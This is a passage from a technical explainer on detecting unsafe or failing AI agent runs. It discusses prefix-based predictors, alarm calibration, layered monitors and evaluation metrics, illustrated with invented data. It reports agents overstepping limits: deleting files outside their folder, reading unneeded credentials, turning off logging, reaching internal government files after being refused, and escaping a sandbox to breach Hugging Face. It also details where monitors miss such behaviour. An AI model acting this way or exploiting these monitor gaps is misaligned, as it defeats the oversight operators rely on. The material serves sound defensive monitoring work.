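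The invented run has seven steps, so a horizon of three makes the prefixes ending at steps 4 to 7 positive. An alarm at step 4 has a lead of 3/7, or 43%. But the unsafe deletion happens at step 6, so that alarm gives the operator only two steps' warning, and an alarm at step 6 would still count as early even though the files were gone. Counting back from the end of the run is reasonable for task failures, but for unsafe acts the analyst should count back from the act.

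### How PrefixGuard learns from outcomes

PrefixGuard, the system Huang and colleagues built, sorts each step into one of 16 event categories (32 for one benchmark). A small network learns these categories together with the failure predictor, so it tends to put steps in the same category when they matter for failure in similar ways.

The predictor is a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a network that keeps a running summary h of the steps so far. After each step it computes

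h_t = GRU(event probabilities at step t, h_{t−1}) and r_t = σ(w·h_t + b),

where r_t is the estimated risk, w and b are learned weights, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The same event can therefore mean high risk after one history and low risk after another. Training compares r_t with the prefix labels and gives each run equal weight, however long it is.

Nobody can read the running summary, so PrefixGuard also builds an automaton from the same events. Cho and colleagues build their automata without labels, but this one groups histories by how often failure followed. It starts with a prefix tree and records, for each history, the number of runs n and the share r that failed within the horizon. Two histories u and v can share a state if

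|r_u − r_v| ≤ 1.36 × (1/√n_u + 1/√n_v),

and if the same test holds after every next event they have in common. Suppose that 10% of runs with one invented history failed soon afterwards, and 30% of runs with another. With 100 runs for each history, the allowed difference is 27 percentage points, so the two can merge. With 400 runs each, it is 14 points, so they stay apart.

This test works poorly for rare failures. If a history occurs in only two runs, the test allows its failure rate to differ by 100 percentage points from that of a state with 1,000 runs. The history can then merge into that state even if both of its runs ended badly and only 1% of the state's runs did. PrefixGuard chooses the compatible state with the closest risk, but if no dangerous state exists yet, it can merge the history into an ordinary one.

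### Setting the alarm threshold from normal runs

Split-conformal calibration chooses a threshold using only normal runs, which suits an operator with few bad ones. The operator sets aside n normal runs that played no part in training, finds the highest risk score in each, and sorts these scores. For a false-alarm budget α, the threshold goes just above the score in position

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, counting from the lowest,

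where the brackets mean rounding up. With 19 invented normal runs and a budget of 10%, k is 18. A new normal run is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. It can raise an alarm only from the top two, so the chance is at most 10%. Because the method uses each run's highest score, the budget covers the whole run rather than each step.

A 10% false-alarm budget is too high when bad runs are rare. At a base rate of 1%, a monitor with 93% recall would have a precision of only 8.6%. Lowering the budget to 1% requires at least 99 normal runs, and lowering it to 0.1% requires at least 999. The invented coding data has only 990 normal runs, so a monitor with a 0.1% budget would never fire.

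The guarantee assumes that future runs resemble the calibration runs, so it no longer applies if the operator changes the agent's model. It also holds only on average over possible calibration sets. On τ²-bench, the false-alarm rate in testing was 10.8% to 13.1%, depending on the horizon. With 718 successful runs for calibration and another 718 for testing, chance alone could explain these rates.

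### What the predictor can see, and when

Huang and colleagues tested PrefixGuard on 62,227 runs from WebArena, τ²-bench, SkillsBench (which tests agents' use of written skills) and TerminalBench (command-line tasks). It had a higher AUPRC than four older methods in all 24 combinations of benchmark and horizon. Averaged over horizons, its advantage over the strongest older method ranged from 12.0 percentage points on TerminalBench to 21.9 on WebArena.

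At a nominal false-alarm limit of 10%, average recall ranged from 56.1% on WebArena to 93.0% on τ²-bench. The table compares the shortest and longest horizons. Missed runs count as zero lead.

| Benchmark | Recall, three steps | Lead, three steps | Recall, no limit | Lead, no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 51.4% | 3.5% | 65.7% | 40.1% |
| τ²-bench | 99.7% | 16.5% | 87.8% | 55.3% |
| SkillsBench | 74.1% | 5.9% | 69.6% | 56.0% |
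| TerminalBench | 96.4% | 22.4% | 87.9% | 62.3% |

A longer horizon gives earlier warnings, but it reduced recall on three of the four benchmarks. Recall doesn't measure how early a warning comes. One of the older methods, which looks for unusual event counts, caught every failed run on three benchmarks, but on average only 4% to 8% of the run was left by the time it flagged them.

The AUPRC figures include predictions made at the last step, when a warning is useless. For a horizon of three steps, the automaton's AUPRC on τ²-bench was 0.638 with the last steps and 0.457 without them. On TerminalBench it fell from 0.398 to 0.179. Removing the last steps also lowers the base rate by about two percentage points on each benchmark, which explains part of the drop but seems too small to explain most of it. The recall figures count only alarms before the last step, so they don't have this problem.

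The order of steps again mattered less than one might expect. A simpler network that averaged the steps so far, ignoring their order, did at least as well as the GRU in 15 of the 24 settings. The GRU had its clearest advantage, about six points, on WebArena and SkillsBench with a horizon of three steps.

Every training set contained at least 2,556 failed runs, and every test task also appeared in training. The results therefore don't show how well PrefixGuard would work on new tasks or with only ten labelled unsafe runs.

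### Reading the automaton and adding rules to it

The automata averaged only 5.0 to 32.3 states, depending on the setting, yet kept the 90.9% of the GRU's AUPRC mentioned in the first section. Using event categories had already lowered the score by 0.4 to 2.4 points.

In the failed phone run from the first section, the automaton entered a state with a 96.5% risk at step 13 of 20 and returned there after more repairs. A successful run of the same task began along the same path, then moved to a low-risk state as the agent restored picture messaging. The two paths show where the runs separated, and the logs show that they separated because only the successful agent changed the network setting.

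The automaton is less dependable as an alarm. On WebArena, it could not raise any alarms with a 10% budget. The budget allowed alarms on at most 12 of the 136 successful calibration runs, but between 15 and 62 of them visited the state with the highest risk, so the threshold had to be set above the highest score. On SkillsBench, a stricter merging test solved nearly all such cases, but the automata grew to between 80 and 167 states. With a 1% budget, a state could raise an alarm only if at most about 1% of normal runs visited it.

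A hand-written rule can split a state that is too broad. Huang and colleagues added the rule that an agent should look something up between any two changes. In one state with an overall risk of 13.8%, the risk was 9.8% when the agent had followed the rule, 15.8% when it had made a change and not yet looked anything up, and 30.8% when it had broken the rule. On τ²-bench, the rule raised the AUPRC without last steps from 0.457 to 0.510. A rule against two consecutive format warnings barely helped on TerminalBench (0.179 to 0.181). The event categories were also rough, since "change" included both rebooting the phone and testing whether it could send messages.

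The five shop-policy checks from the first section, which found violations in 21 of 265 successful runs, read tool calls and results directly instead of using the learned categories. A separate program made the same decisions from the original records, so finding these violations didn't depend on predicting failure.

Retraining can also change when an alarm goes off. In one run, an agent refused the same task six times in a row. Two of three trained automata raised an alarm at the first step, and the third raised one only at the end.

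### Finding the few steps that matter

Giving every prefix the run's final label teaches the predictor to treat harmless early steps as signs of failure. In *When Evidence is Sparse*, Baidya, Liang and colleagues (2026) asked three language models to rate how relevant each turn of failed runs and conversations was to the outcome. Across five data sets, only 4.7% to 11.3% of turns were rated highly relevant, and the first of these came, on average, 59% to 84% of the way through. The models had seen the whole run, so the ratings show where the evidence looks strong in hindsight, and a monitor might first detect it at a different point.

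Baidya and colleagues use multiple-instance learning, which trains on the run's label but lets the model decide which steps deserve attention. Each step k gets a risk score s_k and a weight π_k, and the weights add up to 1. The prediction for the whole run is

r = Σ π_k s_k.

If the first five steps of the invented coding run have risk scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, equal weights give a prediction of 0.34. If the model instead learns weights of 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.15 and 0.70, giving the most weight to the step where the agent looks outside its folder, the prediction rises to 0.72.

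The weights depend on the whole run, which a live monitor doesn't have, so a second network learns to estimate them from the prefix. The final predictor combines the strongest evidence so far with an ordinary prefix prediction. With the same simple threshold rule, this predictor raised the best accuracy from 69.5% to 81.3% on customer-support conversations. The gains on agent runs were only about two percentage points, from 74.8% to 76.8% on AppWorld (tasks using simulated apps) and from 92.5% to 94.6% on ALFWorld.

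Baidya and colleagues also trained a policy to decide when to raise an alarm. The operator sets a number α between 0 and 1, and the policy maximises

α × accuracy − (1 − α) × cost of delay.

A higher α generally makes the policy wait for more evidence, and the operator can change α without retraining. But accuracy counts misses and false alarms equally, so an operator looking for rare failures would need to give misses more weight, as in rule learning.

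The full system reached 78.8% accuracy on AppWorld, while the best prompted language model, with tuned instructions and adjusted probabilities, reached 78.5%. On ALFWorld, the language model did better (96.6% against 94.3%). So tuned judges can give useful warnings, unlike the untuned judge that Huang and colleagues tested, but they are expensive. On AppWorld, each GPT-5.2 decision cost about three cents, roughly 1,100 times as much as one by the trained monitor.

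A short rule can be learned from run labels alone, without prefix labels. The learner can test each candidate rule at every step, count a run as flagged if the rule ever fires, and compare the flags with the run labels. This requires estimating much less than learning a separate weight for every step, which helps when there are only ten unsafe runs.

### Letting risk build up in unsafe runs

The experiments so far concern task failures, poor conversations or similar outcomes. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TRACES*, predict from safety labels instead. In their system, an open language model reads the log, and a GRU estimates risk from that model's internal activity at each step. Training pushes the risk towards zero at every prefix of a safe run. In an unsafe run, early prefixes have little influence and later ones have more. A further penalty,

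max(0, m − ℓ_late + ℓ_early),

applies unless a later prefix of an unsafe run scores higher than an earlier one by at least a margin m, where ℓ is the score before conversion to a probability. This assumes that the evidence grows over time, which would be wrong for a run with one unsafe act at the start and thirty harmless steps after it.

In one unsafe run, an agent collected business contacts, saved personal data, used account credentials and finally created a checkout session without confirmation. The estimated risk rose sharply at step 6, before the checkout.

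Li and colleagues also tried giving every prefix the run's label, and they tested a simpler version that scores each step separately and combines the highest scores. The counts below are calculated from their percentages for ATBench. The last column assumes that 1% of runs are unsafe.

| Version | Unsafe runs flagged before the end | Safe runs flagged before the end | Precision at a 1% base rate |
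|---|---|---|---|
| Run label on every prefix | 86 of 99 | 66 of 101 | 1.3% |
| Full TRACES | 41 of 99 | 13 of 101 | 3.1% |
| Steps scored separately | 23 of 99 | 1 of 101 | 19% |

Copying the label doubled early detection, but the monitor then flagged about two thirds of the safe runs. Li and colleagues prefer the full system because it balances recall and precision better on data where half the runs are unsafe. For an operator with rare unsafe runs, the version that scores steps separately looks more useful, although it misses three quarters of the unsafe runs. It raised only one false alarm among 101 safe runs, but its true false-alarm rate could still be about 5%, which would reduce precision to about 4%.

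TRACES can suggest rules, although it doesn't produce them. It learns eight recurring patterns in the language model's activity, which Li and colleagues interpreted by reading the steps that best matched each one. In one pattern, a tool returns irrelevant web pages and the agent keeps working with them. About 97% of the steps that best matched this pattern came from unsafe runs. The pattern could become a predicate in a rule, but the benchmark runs are synthetic, so it may partly reflect how they were generated.

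### How much does the rest of the run add?

*CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested failure predictors at 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of a run. Each range below runs from the weakest method tested to the strongest.

| Runs | AUROC averaged over the four points | AUROC on finished runs |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym, 376 coding runs | 0.534–0.818 | 0.319–0.850 |
| τ-bench, 660 customer-service runs | 0.541–0.645 | 0.490–0.665 |

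The strongest methods seem to get most of their signal from the early parts of a run. If the method that averaged 0.818 scored no more than 0.850 on finished coding runs, it must have averaged at least 0.807 over the first three points. The same calculation for τ-bench gives at least 0.638. Reading a τ-bench run to the end therefore adds little, but even a finished one is hard to classify.

These scores may overstate what a live monitor could do. A method that counts steps at the 25% point can infer how long the full run will be, since 25 steps at that point means a 100-step run. An operator watching a live run can't make this inference because they don't know when the run is a quarter done.

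Run length can also make other features look useful. On finished SWE-Gym runs, Zhao and colleagues found that adding information about which steps depend on which raised the AUROC by 0.147 when they controlled for run size linearly. The gain disappeared (−0.005) when they used a more flexible control. On τ-bench, the gain was about 0.045 with either control.

Catching a particular fault as it happens may be harder than predicting the outcome. Zhao and colleagues planted 82 faults in which an agent used an outdated version of a file. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the methods caught only 6.1% to 12.2% of them. The researchers treat this result only as a diagnostic because the planted faults didn't pass their checks for realism.

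### Defining the harm and learning the route to it

An operator who can define the harm in advance doesn't need to learn it from labels. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) has an expert choose predicates, treats each combination of them as a state, and has the expert mark some states as unsafe. The software counts how often agents moved from one state to another in past logs and uses those counts to estimate the chance that the current run will reach an unsafe state.

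For example, a household agent must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The states record whether the stove is on, where the agent is and how long it has been away. The agent can turn on the stove and leave without breaking the rule, but the risk rises while it is away, so the monitor can step in before the ten minutes are up.

To illustrate the calculation with the invented coding data, suppose a deletion failed in 60 of the 1,000 runs. In 11 of these, the agent later listed a folder outside /work/app, and 6 of those 11 became unsafe. The other 4 unsafe runs went straight from ordinary work to the unsafe deletion.

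| State in the invented data | Chance of an unsafe deletion later |
|---|---|
| Start of the run | 0.06 × 0.10 + 0.004 = 1% |
| A deletion has failed | 11/60 × 6/11 = 10% |
| The agent has then listed an outside folder | 6/11 = 55% |

If the operator wants an alarm when the risk exceeds 20%, the monitor fires at the folder listing. Here the chain gives the same estimate as counting unsafe runs directly. It is more useful when no logged run has ended in harm. Suppose agents enter an outside folder after 30% of such listings and delete something 5% of the times they enter one. The chain estimates a 1.5% risk after a listing, even if no run contains both steps. This assumes that the next step depends only on the current state, not on how the agent got there.

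ProbGuard adds a small constant to the count of every transition the expert considers possible, so that an unseen one doesn't get a probability of zero. If the logs contain no example of the final, harmful step, its estimated probability depends on this constant. For a state that agents have left 100 times, with four possible next states, a constant of 1 gives the unseen step a probability of about 1%, and a constant of 0.1 gives about 0.1%. More normal runs will lower both figures, but the analyst should check whether the alarms depend on the constant.

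In household tasks, prompting the agent to reconsider when the risk was high reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37%, and the agent still completed 80.4% of the tasks that it completed without monitoring. Stopping the agent under the strictest setting reduced unsafe behaviour by 93.60%, but the agent completed fewer tasks. In simulated driving, at a threshold that raised no false alarms, warnings came up to 15.84 seconds before a violation, though a typical warning may come later.

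This approach should work better than learning from labelled failures when a program can recognise the harm and agents usually pass through familiar intermediate states before reaching it. Deletions outside a folder and payments to a new recipient are good candidates. PrefixGuard is better suited to cases where the operator has thousands of labelled runs and nobody can list the bad states in advance, as with the many ways of failing to repair a phone. Neither method gives a useful warning when an agent goes straight from ordinary work to harm. In the invented run where the agent mistyped a path, only a check on the deletion call could have saved the files.

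## Combining detectors and human review to catch varied misbehaviour

A check on the deletion call would protect the files, but it would not catch an agent that reads a password it doesn't need or makes up a test result. Each kind of detector described so far leaves gaps. Learned rules mostly catch repeats of past failures. An anomaly score may pick out a new kind of failure, but it also flags many harmless runs. A policy check covers only what someone thought to forbid.

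### Gaps that more rules would not close

In The Indian Express's *When AI agents slip the leash*, Chetan Arora of Monash University names four kinds of behaviour that current monitors are likely to miss. The second column suggests what a detector would need in order to catch each one.

| Behaviour | What a detector would probably need |
|---|---|
| Slow, persistent attempts that never look dramatic | Counts over a whole run, or several runs |
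| Coordination between agents | Logs from the whole group |
| An agent editing its own activity log | A second log that the agent can't change |
| An authorised tool used for an unintended purpose | The agent's assignment and the limits of its authority |

More rules about the tool calls in one run would help with the first at most. The fourth is difficult even with good logs, because many organisations have never written down what their agents are allowed to do.

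Many organisations also don't have a clear idea of how their agents normally behave. Help Net Security's *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* (2026) reports on a survey of security professionals by the security company Abnormal AI. Nearly half said their organisations were not at all effective at establishing what normal agent behaviour is, while about two in five rated theirs very or extremely effective. Organisations in the first group can't rely on anomaly scores alone.

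### What each layer passes to the next

One reasonable arrangement has four layers.

| Layer | What it examines | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Policy check | Every call, before it runs | The blocked call and the policy it broke |
| Learned rules and anomaly score | Every run | The run, the step, and the rule or unusual transition that raised the alarm |
| Language-model judge | Flagged runs, with the request and permissions | A verdict with the evidence for it |
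| Human reviewer | Runs that the judge doesn't clear | A label, a failure type and a reason |

Using layers in sequence reduces false alarms but also misses more unsafe runs. If the second layer flags 60% of unsafe runs and the judge upholds 80% of those, only 48% of all unsafe runs reach a reviewer. The second layer should therefore flag generously, since later layers can't catch a run they never receive.

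When detectors work side by side, a run needs to set off only one of them to be flagged. Recall rises if they catch different runs, but their false alarms add up. Averaging their scores would lose some of the benefit, because a run that matches a known failure but otherwise looks ordinary could fall below the threshold. It seems better to give each detector its own share of the reviewers' time. For example, if reviewers can read 50 runs a week, they might read 25 flagged by the rules, 15 flagged by the anomaly score and 10 chosen at random.

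### Hiding one type of failure

An analyst can test whether rules catch types of failure that were absent from the training data. The analyst labels each unsafe run by failure type, removes all runs of one type before learning begins, and tests the learned rules on the removed runs. The analyst then repeats the process for the other types. For example, the analyst could remove every run in which an agent switches off logging, then check whether rules learned from the remaining runs flag the removed ones.

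| Invented failure type | Unsafe runs tested | Flagged | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted files outside its folder | 70 | 68 | 97% |
| Read a credential unrelated to the request | 20 | 18 | 90% |
| Switched off logging (hidden during learning) | 10 | 0 | 0% |
| All types | 100 | 86 | 86% |

Overall recall is as high as 86% only because most test runs belong to types the learner had seen. When the three types are weighted equally, average recall is 62%.

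The analyst has to remove the hidden runs completely. If they stay in the data without their labels, they count as normal, and the learner is penalised for flagging them. A second test that leaves them in is also worthwhile, because an operator's normal runs do contain unlabelled failures of unknown types. The analyst also has to keep the hidden runs from influencing the pool of predicates. If someone added "the agent changed a logging setting" after reading those runs, the test no longer measures how well the rules catch an unfamiliar type of failure.

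The test also works on a small data set, although the result is rough. In the invented coding data, suppose the two runs that the credential rule catches form one type of misbehaviour. With those runs hidden, the learner has no basis for selecting that rule. The backup rule still catches 5 of the other 8 unsafe runs, but it misses both hidden runs.

When a test hides one type of failure from the training data, the result depends on how the analyst divides failures into types. If deleting a file and deleting a folder count as separate types, hiding one leaves near-copies in the training data. *AgentAtlas* (2026) labels the kind of mistake, such as a wrong argument, separately from its effect, such as a privacy leak. Hiding all wrong arguments and hiding all privacy leaks are different tests, and a rule set could pass one and fail the other. *ATBench* (2026) gives each unsafe run a single main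 failure mode. If a run has several faults, annotators choose the one most central to the chain of events.

People should check these type labels. *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 caught 87.1% of the unsafe runs in ATBench but scored 13.5% at naming the failure mode. With labels that inaccurate, many runs of the "hidden" type would remain in training and make coverage look better than it is.

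*UniGuard* (2026) describes a related test of a safety classifier on policies and agent log formats it was not trained on. A detector could do well on both and still miss a new kind of failure.

### What gets past rules made from a benchmark

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Tests the Testers?*, measured how much unsafe behaviour remains after an agent receives rules that deal with every known case. In their system, SafeAudit, a language model writes a "must" or "must not" rule for each test case in a safety benchmark. The researchers then keep a small set of these rules that together prevent all the benchmark's unsafe behaviour. Each environment, a set of tools for one area such as email or travel, needed 7 to 20 rules.

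Next, a language model lists ways to combine the tools, considers where each combination could go wrong, and writes 500 new scenarios per environment. The researchers add the rules to the agent's prompt in sequence and drop a scenario once a judge rates the agent's behaviour safe. The uncovered rate is the share of all generated scenarios that remain unsafe at the end. The main experiment covered 12 environments from three benchmarks, and a later one tested newer models in five environments. The averages below are calculated from the published rates.

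| Agent's model | Environments | Range of uncovered rates | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 12 | 12.8%–78.0% | 45.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 12 | 5.6%–63.2% | 29.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 10.2%–34.6% | 19.0% |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 6.6%–13.4% | 9.1% |

In most environments, more than half of the remaining unsafe cases involved a pattern absent from the benchmark. The others resembled known cases, so the rules didn't always work even on familiar kinds of failure.

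These rates don't show how many unsafe runs a log monitor would miss. SafeAudit's rules are instructions to the agent, and if the agent ignores one, the scenario counts as uncovered even though a check on the log might catch the violation. The rates also include scenarios that the agent would have handled safely without any rules, so GPT-5's low figures may reflect a more careful agent rather than better rules. Those low figures are also close to the main judge's error rate of about 8.5%.

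The prompt for generating scenarios specifies patterns that simple rules won't easily block, which raises the rates. But the method also lowers them, because an agent that behaves inconsistently gets several chances to act safely, and one success permanently removes the scenario. The experiment still gives good evidence that passing a benchmark leaves gaps, but those gaps could be much larger or smaller in ordinary use.

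### Two deployed designs, as their makers describe them

Google and the data company Snowflake have both built layered detectors for agents. The details here come from the companies' own accounts, which don't include independent tests.

Google's Agent Anomaly Detection runs statistical models and small machine-learning models on all traffic. A language model then examines the unusual sessions, and a third layer can inspect individual tool calls and their parameters, according to Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview*. In Google Cloud's technical documentation, a finding includes a confidence score from 0 to 1 and references to detectors.

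Help Net Security's *Google's new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* describes Google's example of an inventory agent. A user asks for 100 items at a time, and the agent calls the same tool repeatedly until it has retrieved the whole catalogue. No call fails or breaks an explicit policy, but the number of calls makes the session a statistical outlier. The language model classifies the exchange as systematic scraping, with critical severity and a probability of 95%. Someone doing a legitimate stock audit might leave a very similar log, so the probability alone shouldn't determine whether the session is treated as misuse.

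The system runs outside the live path, so it doesn't slow the agent down but can't stop the call it is analysing. The operator's software can use a finding to block later calls. Google hasn't given a recall or false-alarm rate for the system, which is in private preview. If misbehaviour looks statistically ordinary, the first layer may never send it to the language model.

Snowflake's detector also has two main stages. A small model screens every run, and a stronger model assesses the suspicious ones with additional context. Snowflake reports reviewers' conclusions about 610 flagged sessions.

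| Reviewers' conclusion | Sessions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed detection | 21 | 3.4% |
| Candidate detection | 2 | 0.3% |
| More context needed | 26 | 4.3% |
| Authorised work | 561 | 92.0% |

Even if all 28 unresolved sessions turned out to be real cases, the confirmed share would be only 8.0%. Most of the false alarms came from legitimate work that looked risky, such as security reviews, troubleshooting and permission checks. The logged actions often weren't enough to judge a session, so reviewers also had to know what the user had originally asked for, who had set the objective, whether anyone had authorised the work and what effect it had. The model's confidence was a poor substitute for this information.

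Snowflake cautions that these figures don't measure accuracy in production, because the detector selected the sessions and the reviewers applied a conservative standard. The detector was designed to catch misuse by people, not agent errors in general, although some confirmed cases involved agents that went beyond the request.

A second account from Snowflake shows how much context can change a detector's results. In about 6,000 sessions from security testers, the detector initially found potentially risky activity by every tester, but it issued no alerts after accounting for their authorisation. The testers would want this, but the same step could also hide an agent that exceeded its task during an authorised test. In about 12,000 runs by engineering staff, the detector flagged three users. One case was a real problem, in which an agent had terminated a process for every user of a cloud workspace.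 The other two were ordinary software development.

### From reviewed alarms to new rules

Reviewers can label each alarm they check, but they need at least three options: unsafe, normal and unresolved. Labelling the 26 Snowflake sessions that needed more context as unsafe or normal would add errors to the training data. Snowflake's reviewers must give a reason for every decision, and later decisions don't overwrite earlier ones. An analyst can then see why a label changed and which rules relied on it.

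The 561 authorised sessions are also useful because they are the normal runs that look most like misuse. A learner needs them to find the conditions that separate misuse from normal runs. But the analyst should record why each run came up for review. Otherwise, a learner trained on reviewed alarms will mostly learn the old detector's choices.

A rule based on one confirmed case may also flag harmless runs. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent looking for public figures on medicine spending in Australia couldn't get them by the normal route and found a way to reach internal files, as TechRadar's *OpenAI’s AI accessed government files, and its disclosure email was weirdly cheerful* describes. Arora argues that a monitor should treat a refusal followed by a different approach as a warning sign. That is a plausible first version of a rule, but it would also flag the flight run from the first section,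 where the agent tried the gift card after the booking system refused the certificate. An analyst might add the condition that the second route leads to data outside the agent's permissions, then count how many fresh normal runs the new version flags.

Confirmed incidents can also serve as permanent tests. OpenAI replayed the records of its agents' July attack on Hugging Face through its expanded monitoring. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the new monitors raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI already knew about the attack when it expanded the system, so the replay doesn't test how well the monitors handle an unfamiliar one.

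Operators also have to retire some rules, or false alarms will accumulate. Before retiring a rule, they should count the unsafe runs that only that rule catches. In the invented coding data, the backup, credential and listing rules together catch nine of the ten unsafe runs.

| Invented rule to retire | Unsafe runs lost | False alarms removed |
|---|---|---|
| Backup | 1 | 2 |
| Credential | 2 | 3 |
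| Listing | 2 | 5 |

The backup rule has the highest precision of the three rules, but removing it would let the fewest unsafe runs go undetected, because the listing rule also catches four of the five unsafe runs that the backup rule catches.

A long period without alarms is a weak reason to retire a rule. If a failure occurs on average once in 10,000 runs, there is a 37% chance that it won't occur in the next 10,000. Better reasons are that the agent no longer has the tool the rule covers, that another rule catches the same runs with fewer false alarms, or that reviewers have rejected nearly all of the rule's alarms and can't find a condition that would fix it. Before retiring a rule, the operator can let it run for a few weeks, recording when it fires without alerting anyone, and replay old incidents without it.

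### Reading runs that nothing flagged

Reviewing alarms shows a detector's precision, which is usually low when unsafe runs are rare, but not its recall. An unsafe run that the detector misses raises no alarm, so nobody reads it, and it looks the same as a normal run in the statistics.

A regular random sample of unflagged runs corrects this. Suppose an operator records 1.2 million runs in a year. The detectors flag 6,000, and reviewers confirm 480 of them as unsafe. Over the same year, the reviewers also read 3,000 random unflagged runs, 250 each month, and find three unsafe ones.

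| Invented yearly estimate | Value |
|---|---|
| Unsafe runs caught | 480 |
| Unsafe runs missed, estimated | 3/3,000 × 1,194,000 = 1,194 |
| Estimated recall | 480/1,674 = 29% |
| Plausible range for recall | about 12% to 66% |

Three runs are too few for a precise estimate, but they rule out the 90% recall the operator might have assumed. Each one may also belong to a type that no detector covers, which would make it more useful for learning than another example of a type already covered. Reviewers should read sampled and flagged runs together without knowing which is which, because they may read less carefully if they expect a run to be normal.

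Snowflake checked for misses differently, using three language models to review every run in its trials, including those the detector had cleared. People then examined the disagreements. This covers far more runs than human sampling could, but a failure that all three models miss would produce no disagreement. The human sample should therefore include some runs that all three models classified as harmless.

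Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* dates the Australian incident to 18 June, but OpenAI identified it only on 11 August, while reviewing past activity. After another incident in September, a review found similar cases whose severity the monitor had underrated. In some alerts, the monitor had treated an agent's failure to get the information it wanted as a sign that it hadn't reached an outside service, although requests had gone out.

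OpenAI is now searching about 50 petabytes of past activity, according to SGGP's *OpenAI cảnh báo đến hơn 100 tổ chức*, and The Indian Express reports that the search costs more than $500,000 a day. Reading a few hundred random runs each month costs far less, but such a small sample could easily have missed the Australian incident too.

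## Testing whether the rules will hold in use

Reading random unflagged runs shows an operator what the detectors miss, but only after months of use. Before switching on a set of rules, the operator needs to use past runs to estimate how many alarms it will raise and how many will be correct.

### From training counts to real use

In the invented coding data, the backup and credential rules together flag 7 of the 10 unsafe runs and 5 of the 990 normal ones, so 58% of the runs they flag are unsafe. Unsafe runs make up 1% of these data but may be much rarer in use. The table changes only this base rate, keeping recall at 70% and the false-alarm rate at 0.51%.

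| Invented base rate | Flags that are right | Plausible range | False alarms per real case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 58% | 23%–85% | 0.7 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 12% | 3%–36% | 7 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.4% | 0.3%–5% | 72 |

The 95% confidence interval is 35% to 93% for recall and 0.16% to 1.2% for the false-alarm rate. One end of each range in the table combines the lowest recall with the highest false-alarm rate, and the other combines the highest recall with the lowest false-alarm rate, so the ranges are somewhat wider than 95% intervals.

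Even these ranges are too optimistic, because the learner chose the rules using the same 1,000 runs. In the rule-learning example, the learner was rerun ten times, leaving out a different unsafe run each time. The resulting rules catch the left-out run only 4 times, whereas the original set catches 7 of the ten unsafe runs. With 40% recall, only about 7% of flags would be right at a base rate of 1 in 1,000. The true figure could be lower still, because the analyst had all ten unsafe runs available when proposing the three candidates, and the false-alarm rate still comes from the training data.

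*Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) tested the precision formula on a detector unrelated to agents. The detector's precision averaged 95.5% in two collections where 100% and 82% of the items were genuine. In a third, where 10.5% were genuine, precision was 18.3%, close to the 17.7% the formula predicted. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) uses the same formula to report results for monitors of agent runs.

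The formula can still fail if the normal runs in the test are easier than those in use. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) tested detectors that flag agents following instructions hidden in tool results. One simple classifier flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless runs but 38.7% of "hard negatives", harmless runs that are difficult to tell from attacks. With attacks in 2% of runs, its precision would be 11.7% if all the harmless runs were ordinary and 3.9% if all were hard. An operator should therefore measure false alarms separately for legitimate work that looks risky. Such work produced most of Snowflake's false alarms.

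### Measures that hide the problem

When unsafe runs are rare, accuracy (the share of runs that a detector classifies correctly) favours detectors that never raise an alarm. If 1 in 1,000 runs is unsafe, such a detector would classify 99.9% of runs correctly, while the invented rules would classify about 99.5% correctly.

F1 has the opposite fault, because a detector that flags everything gets a high F1 when most runs are bad. Its F1 is 2π/(1 + π), where π is the base rate of bad runs. That is 0.02 at a base rate of 1%, 0.67 at 50% and 0.91 at 84%. This is why flagging every SWE-agent run beat the two-condition monitor. F1 also varies with the base rate when the detector stays the same. The invented rules score 0.64 at a base rate of 1% and 0.21 at 0.1%.

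AUROC doesn't depend on the base rate, so an operator can't tell from it whether most alarms will be false. For a rule set that either flags a run or doesn't, AUROC is the average of recall and the share of normal runs not flagged. The invented rules have an AUROC of 0.85 whether 58% or 1.4% of their flags are correct.

AUROC can even rank the worse detector higher. Abbasi and colleagues tested AlignmentCheck, a released monitor that asks a language model whether each action serves the user's request. With Llama 3.3, it had an AUROC of 0.856, against 0.830 for a classifier using ten simple features such as run length and repeated calls. But when they adjusted the AUPRC to a 2% attack rate, AlignmentCheck scored 0.089 and the simple classifier 0.152. AUROC gives as much weight to false-alarm rates of 50% as to rates of 1%, though no reviewer could keep up if half of all safe runs were flagged.

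A low false-alarm rate can also be misleading if it is measured per step. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) describes a monitor for calls in which an agent leaks information. It flagged 5.5% of calls in runs where the agent refused to leak, but 59% of those runs had at least one flag. If each flag stops the agent, the rate per run matters more. The researchers then chose a stricter threshold meant to flag about 5% of the refusing runs, but it flagged 29% of them in the test.

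Recall is more useful when reported at the number of alarms reviewers can read each day. Suppose the invented agent does 2,000 runs a day, two of them unsafe.

| Invented rule set | Alarms a day | Real cases among them | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup | 5 | 1.0 | 50% |
| Backup OR credential | 12 | 1.4 | 70% |
| Backup OR credential OR listing | 22 | 1.8 | 90% |

A team that can read a dozen alarms a day would choose the middle row. These counts come from the training runs, so the team should recalculate the table on new runs before relying on it. The new table should also show the number of runs behind each rate, confidence intervals for the rates, and the precision at two or three plausible base rates.

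### Ways a test can deceive

Most testing mistakes make rules look better than they are. A common exception is leaving an unsafe run unlabelled, because a correct flag on it then counts as a false alarm.

| Mistake | Effect on the result | Test that exposes it |
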